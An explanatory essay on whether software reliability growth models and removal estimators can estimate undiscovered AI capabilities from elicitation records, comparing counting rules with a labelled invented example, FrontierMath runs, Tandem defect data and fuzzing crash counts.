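# What counts as a discovered fault when AI capability elicitation yields graded score gains

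## How software testers turn a count of faults into an estimate of what remains

A software reliability growth model is a curve that gives the expected number of faults found in a program after a given amount of testing. Engineers have used such curves since 1972, when Jelinski and Moranda, and independently Shooman, published the first. If the curve levels off at some total, testers can estimate how many faults remain by subtracting the number they have found so far.

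Capability elicitation is the work researchers do on an AI model after training to get its best performance, through better prompts, access to tools or many attempts at the same task. Like software testing, it produces a series of discoveries, and anyone judging how dangerous a model might be would want to know how much remains to be found. The testers' curve might provide an estimate, but its input is a count, and a rise from 41 to 44 per cent on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) might be one discovery, three or none.

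### Errors, faults and failures

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) adopts the standard vocabulary of the engineering body IEEE. An error is a mistake by a person, a fault is the defect that the mistake leaves in the software, and a failure is an observed departure of the running program from what its users require.

Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of 100 euros or more, and a programmer misreads this as "more than 100". The misreading is the error, and the line of code that makes the wrong comparison is the fault. If three customers then spend exactly 100 euros and each pays for delivery, that one fault has caused three failures. One error can also cause several faults. The measurement guide *Recording problems (incident count metrics)* gives the example of a developer who misunderstands one requirement and carries the mistake into the design, the code and the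 user manual.

Orders of 99 or 250 euros also run through the faulty line, but the wrong comparison gives the right answer for them, so no failure follows. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, calls the inputs that make a fault cause a failure its "fail set". How often a fault causes a failure depends on the size of its fail set and on how often users supply inputs from it. Orders of exactly 100 euros may arrive three times a day, while the input that triggers some other fault arrives once in ten years, so a program with many faults can still be very reliable. Engineers call the mix of inputs and their frequencies the operational profile.

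Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any program of interest has many orders of magnitude more possible inputs than anyone could test. They propose drawing test cases at random in the proportions of the operational profile and analyzing the results statistically.

### The Goel-Okumoto model

Goel and Okumoto published the best-known growth model in 1979. It takes only a few steps to build. Let a be the expected total number of faults in the code at the start, and suppose that every undiscovered fault has the same chance, hour by hour, of causing its first failure. Let b be that discovery rate per fault. The probability that a given fault has still not shown itself after t hours of testing is then e^(−bt), and the probability that it has is 1 − e^(−bt). Multiplying by the number of faults gives the expected number found:

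m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The formula gives zero at t = 0 and approaches a, without passing it, as t grows. The expected number of faults remaining is a − m(t). In practice, testers subtract the number of faults they have found from their estimate of a. Wood calls the remaining faults residual defects.

Discoveries slow down even if testers work as hard in the tenth week as in the first, because fewer faults remain. The slope of the curve is b(a − m(t)), the discovery rate per fault times the number of faults left, so each removal lowers the overall rate by the same amount, b.

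Musa and Ackerman print the output of a program that fits a curve of this form to one project. The testers had seen 98 failures, not counting repeats, in 11.03 hours of processor time. The program estimated a at 105, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 101 and 115. The best estimate was therefore that seven faults remained, and the confidence limits gave a range of three to seventeen. The share remaining (undiscovered events divided by total events) was about 7 per cent. For the curve to reach 98 at that point, b has to be about 0.25 per hour, which gives each remaining fault slightly more than a one-in-five chance of being found in the next hour of testing. On the same curve, the first hour yields about 23 faults and the twelfth between one and two.

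Such estimates can be accurate. Wood applied the model at Tandem Computers, which made computers for businesses that could not tolerate downtime. Before shipment, the model estimated that three sets of code had 33, 33 and 10 residual defects, and 34, 28 and 9 were found in the first year after shipment. Wood says he had to adjust the data or the technique for each release, which makes the match somewhat less impressive.

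The same method can be badly wrong early in testing. In the seventh week of one Tandem release, it estimated a total of 400 or 5,000 faults, depending on how the same test hours were expressed, when the right value was about 100. Lyu reports two common problems with the estimated total. Sometimes it is barely above the number of faults already found, so the software looks nearly free of faults, and sometimes it is infinite. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council report on American defence systems, concludes that growth models have at best limited use for predicting reliability during development, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new defects.

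### A curve with no ceiling

The assumption that all faults are equally easy to find is plainly false for most software. The easy ones tend to go first. Musa and Okumoto built that into a rival curve in 1984, the logarithmic Poisson model:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

Here λ₀ is the discovery rate at the start of testing, and θ sets how fast the rate declines. Each discovery lowers the rate by a constant proportion, whereas in the Goel-Okumoto model each discovery lowers it by a constant amount. The expected total grows logarithmically with testing time, so it has no upper limit and keeps rising as testing continues, even though discoveries become rarer.

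The data may be little help in choosing between the curves. Lyu gives a typical test record of 24 failures in 72 hours, with a count for every eight hours. Fitting both curves to it by maximum likelihood (picking the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable) gives the following cumulative totals.

| Hours of testing | Observed | Goel-Okumoto | Logarithmic Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
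| 24 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| 40 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| 56 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| 72 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 144 | – | 29 | 34 |
| 720 | – | 30 | 60 |

Both curves stay within about two failures of the record throughout the 72 hours. After that, the Goel-Okumoto curve levels off just short of 30, which implies that about six faults remain. The logarithmic curve reaches 60 after ten times as much testing and is still rising, so it gives no estimate of how many faults remain. It can only forecast how many more faults a further stretch of testing will find.

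Wood concedes that an infinite number of failures in a finite program is absurd if taken literally, but he defends the model that assumes it because programmers rewrite the code long before testers could find every failure. Musa and Ackerman recommend the model where users exercise some parts of a program far more than others.

### What the models take for granted about a fault

Both formulas would work as well for species in a forest or misprints in a book as for software faults, provided that the things counted behave in certain ways.

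The faults have to be discrete, because each discovery adds exactly one to the count. They also have to be distinct, so that testers can recognise a second report of an old fault and leave it out. At Tandem, 30 to 40 per cent of all problem reports did not concern a new defect, and many of these were duplicates.

The faults also have to be comparable. Lyu lists, among the assumptions of the 1972 model, that every fault is equally likely to be encountered and equally severe. He regards that model as practically indistinguishable from Goel and Okumoto's. Real faults vary, so testers usually sort them before counting. Tandem graded its problem reports from 0 (no impact on the customer) to 3 (intolerable), fed only grades 2 and 3 into the model, and counted each as one. Bayesian statisticians object that the number of faults matters less than their effects, because a program with several faults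 in code that hardly anyone runs may be more reliable than a program with a single fault in code that everyone runs.

The Goel-Okumoto model also assumes that the total number of faults is fixed. If programmers add new code halfway through testing, the flattening curve turns upwards again, and Wood had to fit two of his releases in two stages for this reason. Finally, the model assumes that each fault is removed as soon as testers find it, and that removing it does not create another. Wood says that neither assumption holds in practice. Delay is harmless as long as nobody counts repeat failures from a fault that is awaiting correction, but bad corrections are a problem because they add to the total that the model holds fixed.

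Two further conditions are that each hour of testing should be as effective as any other, and that finding one fault should not affect the chance of finding the next. Wood compared processor time, calendar days and the number of test cases as measures of test time at Tandem, and only processor time gave credible results.

### Elicitation beside testing

The definition of elicitation in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is work that unlocks or enhances a model's latent abilities after training, in order to understand what it can do. The institute is a British government body that tests AI models. It lists five kinds of technique:

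- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the researcher or a program picks the best
- an agent scaffold, which is software that leads the model through a task in repeated steps
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a particular kind of task, serves the same purpose. This effort is needed because a model's answer to a plain question may badly understate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. According to the institute, research has found that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using five to twenty times more computation in training.

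Elicitation effort can replace test time on the horizontal axis. Researchers may measure it in runs, tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), money or hours of their own work, but nobody has shown that any of these can serve the purpose that processor time served at Tandem. An hour spent inventing a new scaffold is hardly equivalent to an hour spent rerunning an old one. Elicitation researchers also do not draw their trials at random from an operational profile. They look for the best result and choose each trial based on the last.

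Elicitation aims to bring out a model's abilities, so it has no step that corresponds to repairing a fault. When a new prompt gets a model to solve a task, nobody removes that ability before the next run, and the researchers add the prompt to their stock of methods. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes a cycle that is closer to debugging. In red teaming, people or other AI models write adversarial prompts to draw out harmful capabilities, and the developers then repeat the safety training on the prompts that succeeded to stop the behaviour.

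The missing repair affects the arithmetic less than one might expect. The term e^(−bt) is the probability that a fault has not yet shown itself, which is the same whether or not somebody later corrects the fault. Lyu notes that the exponential curve still holds when a fault causes repeated failures, provided the analyst counts only the first. A count of first occurrences could therefore follow the same curve in elicitation.

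Repair also shows which failures share a cause, and elicitation has no good substitute for this. When the programmer corrects the comparison in the delivery rule, all three customers' complaints stop, which confirms that they had one cause. An elicitation researcher can withdraw a technique and see how far the score drops, but the drop depends on which other techniques are in use.

That dependence also undermines the idea of a fixed total. Removing a software fault ideally leaves the same program with one defect fewer. A successful elicitation technique stays available and can be combined with later ones, so one find can make others easier, or possible for the first time. For example, a scaffold that was useless on its own may raise scores once the model has a command line. The institute's five kinds of technique already allow 31 combinations, if each is either on or off and at least one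 is on. The closest parallel in software is a programmer who adds code during the test.

The outcomes are graded, too. A program either meets a requirement or departs from it, and testers can call each departure a failure. No requirement lays down what a model ought to score, and a gain can be a tenth of a point or thirty points. Somebody has to adopt a counting rule, a definition that decides which outcomes of elicitation make up one discovery event, before either formula has anything to work on. The choice matters, since different rules can draw quite different estimates from one and the same record. The candidates are these:

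- each new best, meaning a run whose score exceeds the best-so-far score (the highest that any configuration has reached up to then)
- each point added to the score
- each newly solved task, meaning one that no earlier run or configuration had solved
- each new technique family, a group of methods that researchers treat as one kind, such as tool access
- the crossing of a threshold, a level of performance that somebody has marked in advance as dangerous

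## One elicitation record counted five ways

Applying every counting rule to the same record shows how far apart their estimates can be. The record is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. With a plain prompt, a model solves 10 of a benchmark's 60 tasks. Researchers then spend 20 rounds of equal effort on elicitation, each time trying one configuration (a combination of prompt, tools and scaffold) on all 60 tasks. Nine rounds produce a new best score.

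| Round | Best-so-far score | Gain | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | Better prompt |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | Reworded prompt |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | Access to a command line |
| 5 | 23 | 1 | Access to a second tool |
| 7 | 25 | 2 | Picking the best of several answers |
| 9 | 26 | 1 | Picking from more answers |
| 12 | 30 | 4 | Several copies of the model working together |
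| 15 | 31 | 1 | Clearer roles for the copies |
| 18 | 33 | 2 | One more copy |

The other eleven rounds did not improve on the best score, but some of them solved tasks that no earlier round had solved, because different configurations succeed on different tasks. The number of tasks solved by at least one run rose from 30 after round 10 to 42 after round 20, with the 10 baseline tasks included in both counts.

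### Fitting the curve to two counts

The Goel-Okumoto curve has two unknowns, the expected total a and the discovery rate b, so two counts are enough to fix both. Split the record into two halves of equal effort, with n₁ events in the first half and n₂ in the second. Because b is constant, the same proportion x of the undiscovered events survives each half. (If the whole record took effort T, then x is e^(−bT/2).) The first half should yield a(1 − x) events and leave ax undiscovered, and the second half should yield the same proportion of what was left:

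n₁ = a(1 − x)

n₂ = ax(1 − x)

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one gives x = n₂/n₁. Putting that back into the upper equation gives the total, and the number left after both halves is ax²:

total = n₁²/(n₁ − n₂)

remaining = n₂²/(n₁ − n₂)

share remaining = (n₂/n₁)²

Six of the nine new bests came in the first ten rounds and three in the last ten. This gives an estimated total of 6²/(6 − 3) = 12 new bests, of which three, or 25 per cent, remain to be found.

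The formulas work only if n₁ exceeds n₂. Equal counts make the denominator zero, which corresponds to a straight line that never levels off, and a larger count in the second half makes the total negative. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns more generally that growth models might not give reasonable results on data without a growth trend.

Biologists use the same formula to estimate fish populations. They electrofish a closed section of stream, remove the fish they catch, and make a second pass with the same effort. *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods* (Lockwood and Schneider, 2000) gives an example in which catches of 200 fish and then 95 lead to an estimate of 381.

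Their estimates are accurate under much the same conditions as the growth model's. The total must be fixed, and all the fish must be equally easy to catch on both passes. In two Norwegian streams, fish seem to have avoided the electric current on the second pass, and the estimates may have been as much as 50 per cent too low. Elicitation researchers would also underestimate the total if the remaining discoveries were harder to make than the early ones.

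Lockwood and Schneider describe a way to check whether catching has become harder after the first pass. The team marks the fish from the first pass and puts them back. If catching has not become harder, the second pass should bring in as many fish as the first, including the marked ones. In one of their examples, the team marks 100 fish and later catches 80, 10 of them marked. The removal formula, applied to the first 100 fish and the 70 new ones, gives a population estimate of 333, while the proportion of marked fish in the second catch gives an estimate of 744.

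Solved tasks allow a similar check because they stay on the benchmark. Researchers can see whether later rounds solve as many tasks as earlier ones, counting tasks that had already been solved.

### The five estimates

The table applies the two-halves formulas to the invented record under five counting rules. The ceiling is the highest score each fit implies, in tasks out of 60.

| Counting rule | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Estimated total | Remaining | Share remaining | Ceiling |
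|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new best | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 40.7 |
| A new best at least 4 above the last one counted | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 35.5 |
| Each score point | 16 | 7 | 28.4 | 5.4 | 19% | 38.4 |
| Each task solved for the first time by any run | 20 | 12 | 50 | 18 | 36% | 60 (all runs together) |
| Each new technique family | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 35.9 |

For score points, the ceiling is the final score of 33 plus the 5.4 points remaining. New bests have to be converted into points first. The nine new bests raised the score by 23 points, or about 2.6 each, so three more would add about 7.7 if future gains are as large on average as past ones.

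Under the four-point rule, the new bests at rounds 1, 4, 9 and 12 count as events, with scores of 14, 22, 26 and 30. Together they cover 20 points, an average of five each, so half an event adds 2.5 points to the score of 33.

The technique families are prompting, tool use, best-of-several selection and, in the second half, the multi-agent scaffold, in which several copies of the model work together. The counts are the same as for the four-point rule, but the ceiling is slightly higher because the four families account for all 23 points.

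The estimated total of 50 newly solved tasks, plus the 10 solved at baseline, equals the 60 tasks on the benchmark, so the fit implies that every task would eventually be solved by some run.

### How little nine events can settle

Estimates from counts this small are very uncertain. Lockwood and Schneider give the variance of the estimated total as n₁²n₂²(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁ − n₂)⁴. For the 200 and 95 fish, the estimate is 381 with a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 30. For the six and three new bests, the estimate is 12 with a standard error of 6. A range of two standard errors either way runs from 0 to 24, so with nine new bests already found, anywhere from none to fifteen could remain. For newly solved tasks, the estimate is 50 with a standard error of 21.

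Even these ranges are probably too narrow. According to the documentation of *removal*, a function in the statistical language R that computes such estimates for fish surveys, the usual confidence intervals are approximately correct when the estimated population is above 200, but between 50 and 200 a 95 per cent interval behaves more like a 90 per cent one. None of the five totals in the table is above 50.

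Moving a single new best by two rounds changes the estimate greatly. If the new best at round 9 had come at round 11, the counts would be five and four, and the formula would give 16 new bests remaining and a ceiling of 74, although the benchmark has only 60 tasks. If the new best at round 12 had come at round 10, the counts would be seven and two, and the formula would give 0.8 remaining and a ceiling of 35.

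The split of six new bests in the first half and three in the second also doesn't prove that discoveries were slowing down. If new bests had arrived at a constant rate, six or more of the nine would have fallen in the first half by chance about a quarter of the time. Besides, new bests tend to become rarer in any long series of trials, since each has to beat all the runs before it.

The 23 score points arrived in nine batches. The six points at round 4, for example, came from one change, so counting them as six discoveries adds no information about how many changes are left to find.

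### Why the rules disagree

Since the share remaining is (n₂/n₁)², a rule can affect it only by changing the ratio between the two counts. Rules differ partly in how they weight each gain. Counting every new best as one gives the one-point gain at round 5 the same weight as the six-point gain at round 4, while counting points gives the larger gain six times the weight. In this record, the second half has half as many new bests as the first but slightly less than half as many points, so counting points instead of new bests lowers the share remaining from 25 to 19 per cent.

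A minimum gain makes the estimate sensitive in a different way, because one task can decide whether a gain counts. The last two new bests took the score from 30 to 33, one short of the four points needed, so neither counts. If the configuration at round 18 had solved one more task, the score would have been 34 and the counts would have been three and two. The estimate would then be four events remaining out of nine, or 44 per cent, and the ceiling would rise from 35.5 to about 53. One task out of 60 is well within the variation expected between two runs of the same configuration.

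The counts also disagree because newly solved tasks measure a different quantity. Every other row describes the best single configuration, which solves 33 tasks. The configurations solve 42 different tasks between them, so the best one misses at least nine that another solves. The ceilings of 60 and 40.7 therefore estimate different quantities, and both could be right.

Which of the two matters depends on what a user can do. A user who must choose one configuration and trust its answers gets the best-so-far score. A user gets the union only by running all the configurations and recognising the correct answer when one of them produces it. Recognising it may be easy for a program meant to break into a computer, which either works or does not, and very hard for a proposed chemical synthesis.

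The union also requires tasks that a model cannot solve by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 20 random guesses include the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

### The same gap in real runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are nearly impossible to guess. The best single run solved 29 per cent of the 290 problems in the benchmark's three lower tiers, while all the runs together, by models from several developers, solved 57 per cent.

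Problems in the hardest tier, Tier 4, show how one event can look under different rules. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that solved 15 of 48 problems, when the previous best was 19 per cent, or nine problems. Earlier runs had between them solved 13 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four others. That run is one new best, six points or four newly solved tasks. (It came from a new model rather than from better elicitation of an old one, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

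A run can also add to the union of solved problems without setting a new best score. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems when Epoch ran it through the web application and six when Epoch used its own scaffold, for a total of eight different problems.

The union of problems solved in at least one run also means little without the number of runs. Epoch ran GPT-5.4 ten times on Tier 4, and those runs together solved 38 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that all runs by all models together solved 42 per cent.

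The two-halves formula can be tested on data from the 2025 study. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the lower tiers 32 times with the same scaffold and reported how many problems it had solved at least once after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 runs. Each doubling gives two halves of equal effort. For example, GPT-5 solved 85 problems in one run and 16 more in the second, so the estimated total after two runs is 85²/(85 − 16), or about 105.

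| Runs | Problems solved so far | Two-halves estimate of the total | Problems solved after twice as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 105 | 114 |
| 4 | 114 | 116 | 123 |
| 8 | 123 | 124 | 130 |
| 16 | 130 | 130 | 134 |
| 32 | 134 | 134 | – |

Every estimate that can be checked was too low. Each was barely above the number of problems already solved, which is one of the two failures Lyu reports for software, and the number solved exceeded it after the next doubling. The most likely reason is that the problems differ in difficulty, so the easy ones dominate the early counts and the curve seems to flatten too soon.

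Epoch AI extrapolated in another way. Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before, which suggests that GPT-5 would level off below 50 per cent. As a check, Epoch drew ten unsolved problems at random and gave the model 100 more attempts at each, and it solved none. Epoch still allows that the curve might keep rising very slowly with no upper limit.

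The 32 runs test only one kind of elicitation, repeated attempts with a fixed configuration. Epoch's other results suggest that changing the configuration matters too. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one such problem.

### What researchers have published

Nobody appears to have published a reliability growth model fitted to a real elicitation record as of October 2026, though a short search could have missed one. Researchers have used growth models on AI systems, but to count failures. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) mentions models that a group built in 2019 from data on autonomous vehicles, and *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) reviews eight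 growth models, including Goel and Okumoto's, for forecasting outages of machine-learning services. In both cases something had visibly stopped working, so there was little doubt about what to count.

The Goel-Okumoto formula itself appears in work on AI agents, but with a different meaning. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) treats an agent's run as a series of steps, each of which may end the run in success or failure. In the simplest version, if every step has a small chance of success and a much smaller chance of failure, the probability of success within t steps is approximately 1 − e^(−bt).

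That is the Goel-Okumoto curve with the parameter *a* fixed at one. The horizontal axis is the length of a single run, and since the total is known in advance, the curve cannot show how much remains to be found. The paper's tests used only simulated runs, and it leaves records from real agent benchmarks to future work.

The closest published method, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), forecasts how many tasks a model will solve at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p were the same for every task, the expected number of tasks solved would follow the Goel-Okumoto curve exactly, with a equal to the number of tasks.

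They let p vary from task to task instead, and assume its values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fitted the distribution to 10,000 attempts spread across a whole benchmark and compared the forecasts with 10,000 attempts at each task. The forecasts were much more accurate than those of earlier methods, which mostly fitted a power law to the combined score.

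The important limit for elicitation is that p has to stay fixed. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which an attempt builds on earlier ones, such as a model reflecting on its mistakes or repairing code after seeing it fail. Most of the changes in the invented record would also alter p.

Other researchers work without a total. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the probability that an AI system will next fail in a way that testers have not yet seen. It extends statistician I. J. Good's 1953 method for estimating how likely the next item in a sample is to be of a new type. Testers may check the estimate as often as they like and stop when it is low enough, but they still have to decide which failures belong to the same type.

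The UK AI Security Institute describes a tool called optstop that tells evaluators to stop repeating a test once the credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. The interval can show how well a given configuration performs, but not whether an untried one would perform better.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply another part of software reliability theory. They estimate the probability that a language model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, weighting tasks by an operational profile. They assume a fresh session for every task, and no quantity in their model grows with testing.

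*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists reliability growth across model versions as a research direction. It says one obstacle is that AI systems have no agreed definition of failure.

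## What happened in software when the counting rule changed

Software engineers have the same trouble deciding what to count, and have had it for longer. When a tester files a report, a developer decides whether it describes a new defect, and engineers can fit a growth model to either the reports or the defects. Wood fitted the Goel-Okumoto model to both counts for two releases of Tandem's software, so his results show how changing the counting rule affected real estimates.

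### Reports and defects at Tandem

Tandem's testers recorded failures as problem reports. Developers called the 30 to 40 per cent that revealed no new defect "smoke". Some came from people who had misunderstood how the software should behave, but most were repeat reports of known defects, because several groups were using the same products at once.

Developers analysed about half of the reports within a week and 90 per cent within two, so the count of confirmed defects lagged the count of reports by roughly two weeks. Because a manager deciding whether to ship wants the latest figures, Wood tested whether managers could use the count of reports in place of the count of defects.

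Both counts include only defects in the two highest severity grades. Wood excluded milder problems because the test data could not predict how many there were. Testers rarely reported them, since these problems did not hold up their work. Wood's estimate of 33 remaining defects therefore covers only serious ones.

The table shows his final estimates under each rule.

| Release | What Wood counted | Found in testing | Estimated total | Remaining | Share remaining |
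|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Problem reports | 195 | 278 | 83 | 30% |
| 2 | Defects | 120 | 184 | 64 | 35% |
| 3 | Problem reports | 101 | 147 | 46 | 31% |
| 3 | Defects | 61 | 84 | 23 | 27% |

The shares differ by four or five percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of the fits. Wood found that the width of a 90 per cent confidence interval was often more than twice the number of remaining defects.

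To convert reports into defects, he multiplied by the proportion of reports that had turned out to be defects. In Release 2 that was 120 out of 195, or 62 per cent, which converts 278 reports into 171 defects, against 184 from the defect count. For Release 3, the conversion gives 88 defects, against 84 from the defect count. The reports also gave steadier early estimates because there were more of them. In week 8 of Release 3, the defect count gave an estimated total of 163 and the converted reports gave 127, and both estimates later fell below 90.

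Testing found 61 defects in Release 3, and 20 more were found in the first year after it shipped. About a quarter of the 81 had therefore remained at shipment, close to both estimates. For Release 2, both estimates were much too high. The defect count implied that 64 defects remained and the converted reports implied 51, but only eight were found in the first year, or 6 per cent of all those found. Switching from one count to the other would hardly have reduced the error.

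Wood's explanation is that Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so its remaining defects had little chance to cause trouble. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and its testing began before Release 2's had ended. Tandem's staff recorded each defect against the release they were testing at the time, so a defect left over from Release 2 could be recorded under Release 3.

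Wood therefore treated the two as a single release that received new code partway through. He fitted one curve to the defects found before the new code arrived and another to those found afterwards. He then shifted the discoveries to when testers would have been expected to make them had all the code been there from the start. The merged record contained 181 defects and gave an estimated total of 214. The difference of 33 was close to the 28 found in the first year.

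He says the overlap was evident during testing, so he was not correcting the model in hindsight, though he also writes that the overestimate led him to examine Release 2 more closely. Deciding which release a defect belongs to is also a counting rule, and at Tandem it mattered far more than whether to count reports or defects.

Wood also had to decide whose discoveries to count. Groups that were not testing a product directly also reported defects in it, and in Release 4 they reported a larger share of the total than usual. Wood kept those defects in the count and added the groups' test hours to the horizontal axis. Elicitation researchers who count techniques published by outsiders would likewise need to know how much effort the outsiders spent.

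The choice of curve mattered more than the choice between reports and defects. In Release 1, testing and the first year together found 134 defects. The Goel-Okumoto estimate was 133, but other curves with a ceiling, fitted to the same counts, gave totals from 102 to 462. The highest total came from a model that assumes, more realistically, that some faults are easier to find than others.

### Why a constant ratio does no harm

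Wood's two counts gave similar answers because a fairly steady proportion of reports turned out to be defects. Suppose that every defect produced exactly k reports. Each weekly count would be k times as large, and a curve with the same discovery rate b and k times the total a would fit the reports just as well as the original curve fitted the defects. If testers have found n defects, the share remaining is

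(ka − kn)/ka = (a − n)/a

so k cancels. Nobody needs to know k to estimate the share remaining, although converting the answer back into a number of defects does require it.

Wood relied on this property to publish his data. Tandem kept its real figures confidential, so he rescaled them to give Release 1 100 defects and 10,000 hours of testing. An appendix proves that the estimated total grows in proportion to the counts under all three of his fitting methods, and that stretching the time axis does not change it. His paper therefore doesn't show how many defects Tandem's software contained, but the rescaling does not affect the shares of defects remaining.

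Counting each defect k times does change the error bars. Under maximum likelihood, the confidence interval for b narrows in proportion to 1/√k, so counting each one four times would halve the interval's width, although the testers would have learned nothing new. An elicitation researcher who counts a six-point gain as six events gets the same false precision.

A rule does harm when its ratio to the true events changes during testing. Suppose testers find 60 defects in the first half of their effort and 30 in the second. The two-halves formula gives a total of 120, with 25 per cent remaining. If each defect produces 1.5 reports throughout, the counts are 90 and 45, and the answer is still 25 per cent. But if each defect produces 1.5 reports in the first half and two in the second, the counts are 90 and 60. The estimated total becomes 270 reports, of which 120, or 44 per cent, remain. With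 r₁ reports per defect in the first half and r₂ in the second, the general result is

share remaining by reports = (r₂/r₁)² × share remaining by defects

The square makes small drifts expensive. Here the ratio rose by a third, and the estimate nearly doubled.

The formula also accounts for one of the disagreements in the invented elicitation record. The first half had 20 newly solved tasks and six new bests, or about 3.3 tasks per new best. The second half had 12 newly solved tasks and three new bests, or four tasks per new best. The ratio rose by a factor of 1.2, and multiplying 25 per cent by 1.2² gives the 36 per cent obtained by counting solved tasks.

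Tandem's ratios of reports to defects drifted a little, and the estimates moved in the direction the formula implies. In Release 3, 54 of the first 84 reports were new defects, but only seven of the last 17 were. Reports per defect rose, and counting reports gave a higher estimate of the share remaining than counting defects did. In Release 2, new defects made up 26 of the 49 reports in the first three weeks and 94 of the 146 after that. Reports per defect fell, and counting reports gave the lower estimate.

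The same test applies to severity filtering. Leaving out minor defects does not affect the share remaining if serious defects make up a constant proportion of discoveries. If testers tend to find serious defects early, the filtered count flattens sooner than the full count, and the estimate of the share remaining is too low for defects as a whole. It is impossible to tell from Tandem's records whether this happened, because testers seldom reported minor defects.

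A ratio that holds during testing may also change after release. Wood notes that the proportion of smoke usually rises once the software has shipped, because many customers run into the same failure. Applying the 62 per cent from testing to customer reports would therefore probably overestimate the number of new defects.

### Crashes and bugs in fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing with generated inputs. A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, alters them at random, runs the program on each result and keeps the inputs that do something interesting, such as reaching new code. It also saves every input that makes the program crash. Thousands of these crashing inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers use automatic rules to remove duplicates before counting bugs.

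AFL, a widely used fuzzer, compares crashes by their coverage profiles, which record the jumps each run makes between blocks of code. It counts a crash as unique if the run made a jump that no earlier crash had made, or lacked one that all earlier crashes had in common. If a program calls the same broken function from two branches, one for inputs that begin with the letter a and one for all others, AFL can count two unique crashes for that one bug.

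Other fuzzers compare call stacks. When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were still running, with the most recent at the top. The fuzzer reduces the top entries, usually three to five, to a short code called a stack hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as the same bug.

The bug count depends on how many entries go into the hash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a small example. Two different parts of a program call a faulty function that damages a piece of text, and the program crashes two function calls later when it tries to output the text. A hash of three entries correctly counts the crashes as one bug. A hash of five also includes the two callers, so it counts the same bug twice. A hash of two leaves out the faulty function, so if another function damages text in the same way, it counts both bugs as one.

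To find out how often this happens in practice, Klees and colleagues ran AFL and a modified version called AFLFast on an old copy of a program named cxxfilt. The 24-hour runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule counted as unique. Developers had by then been repairing cxxfilt for years, so the team built 812 versions, one for each change to its source code, and ran every crashing input on all of them. If two inputs stopped causing crashes after the same change, the team attributed both crashes to the same bug. They also read each of those changes to check that it fixed only one bug.

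Nine repairs accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. AFL's rule had therefore overcounted the bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashes did much better, but the 595 distinct hashes were still 66 times the number of bugs.

Counting stack hashes also missed bugs, because about 16 per cent of the hashes came from crashes of more than one bug. One bug produced only two crashing inputs, and both had hashes shared with other bugs, so a researcher counting hashes could have discarded it as a duplicate.

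Neither rule gives a count proportional to the number of bugs. One bug produced 31,103 crashing inputs and 362 hashes, while another produced 568 inputs and a single hash. A bug that is easy to trigger keeps producing "unique" crashes long after its discovery, so the number of crashes per bug should rise with testing time. A growth curve fitted to the crashes could then imply that many bugs remained after the fuzzer had found them all. Hashes shared by different bugs have the opposite effect, because the more hashes the researchers have on file, the more likely it is that the first crash from a new bug matches one of them.

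The choice of count can also change which tool looks better. AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL, a difference that would arise by chance about once in ten billion times. Its advantage in bugs found was slight and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066, against the usual limit of 0.05). Only about a quarter of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed had counted bugs directly.

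Klees and colleagues leave open whether cxxfilt is typical. In *FuzzerAid*, Kallingal Joshy and Le (2022) found a similar pattern in four other projects, where 15 known bugs had produced 3,020 crashes. The best existing fuzzer sorted the crashes into 40 groups, and others sorted them into more than 100 or even more than 1,000.

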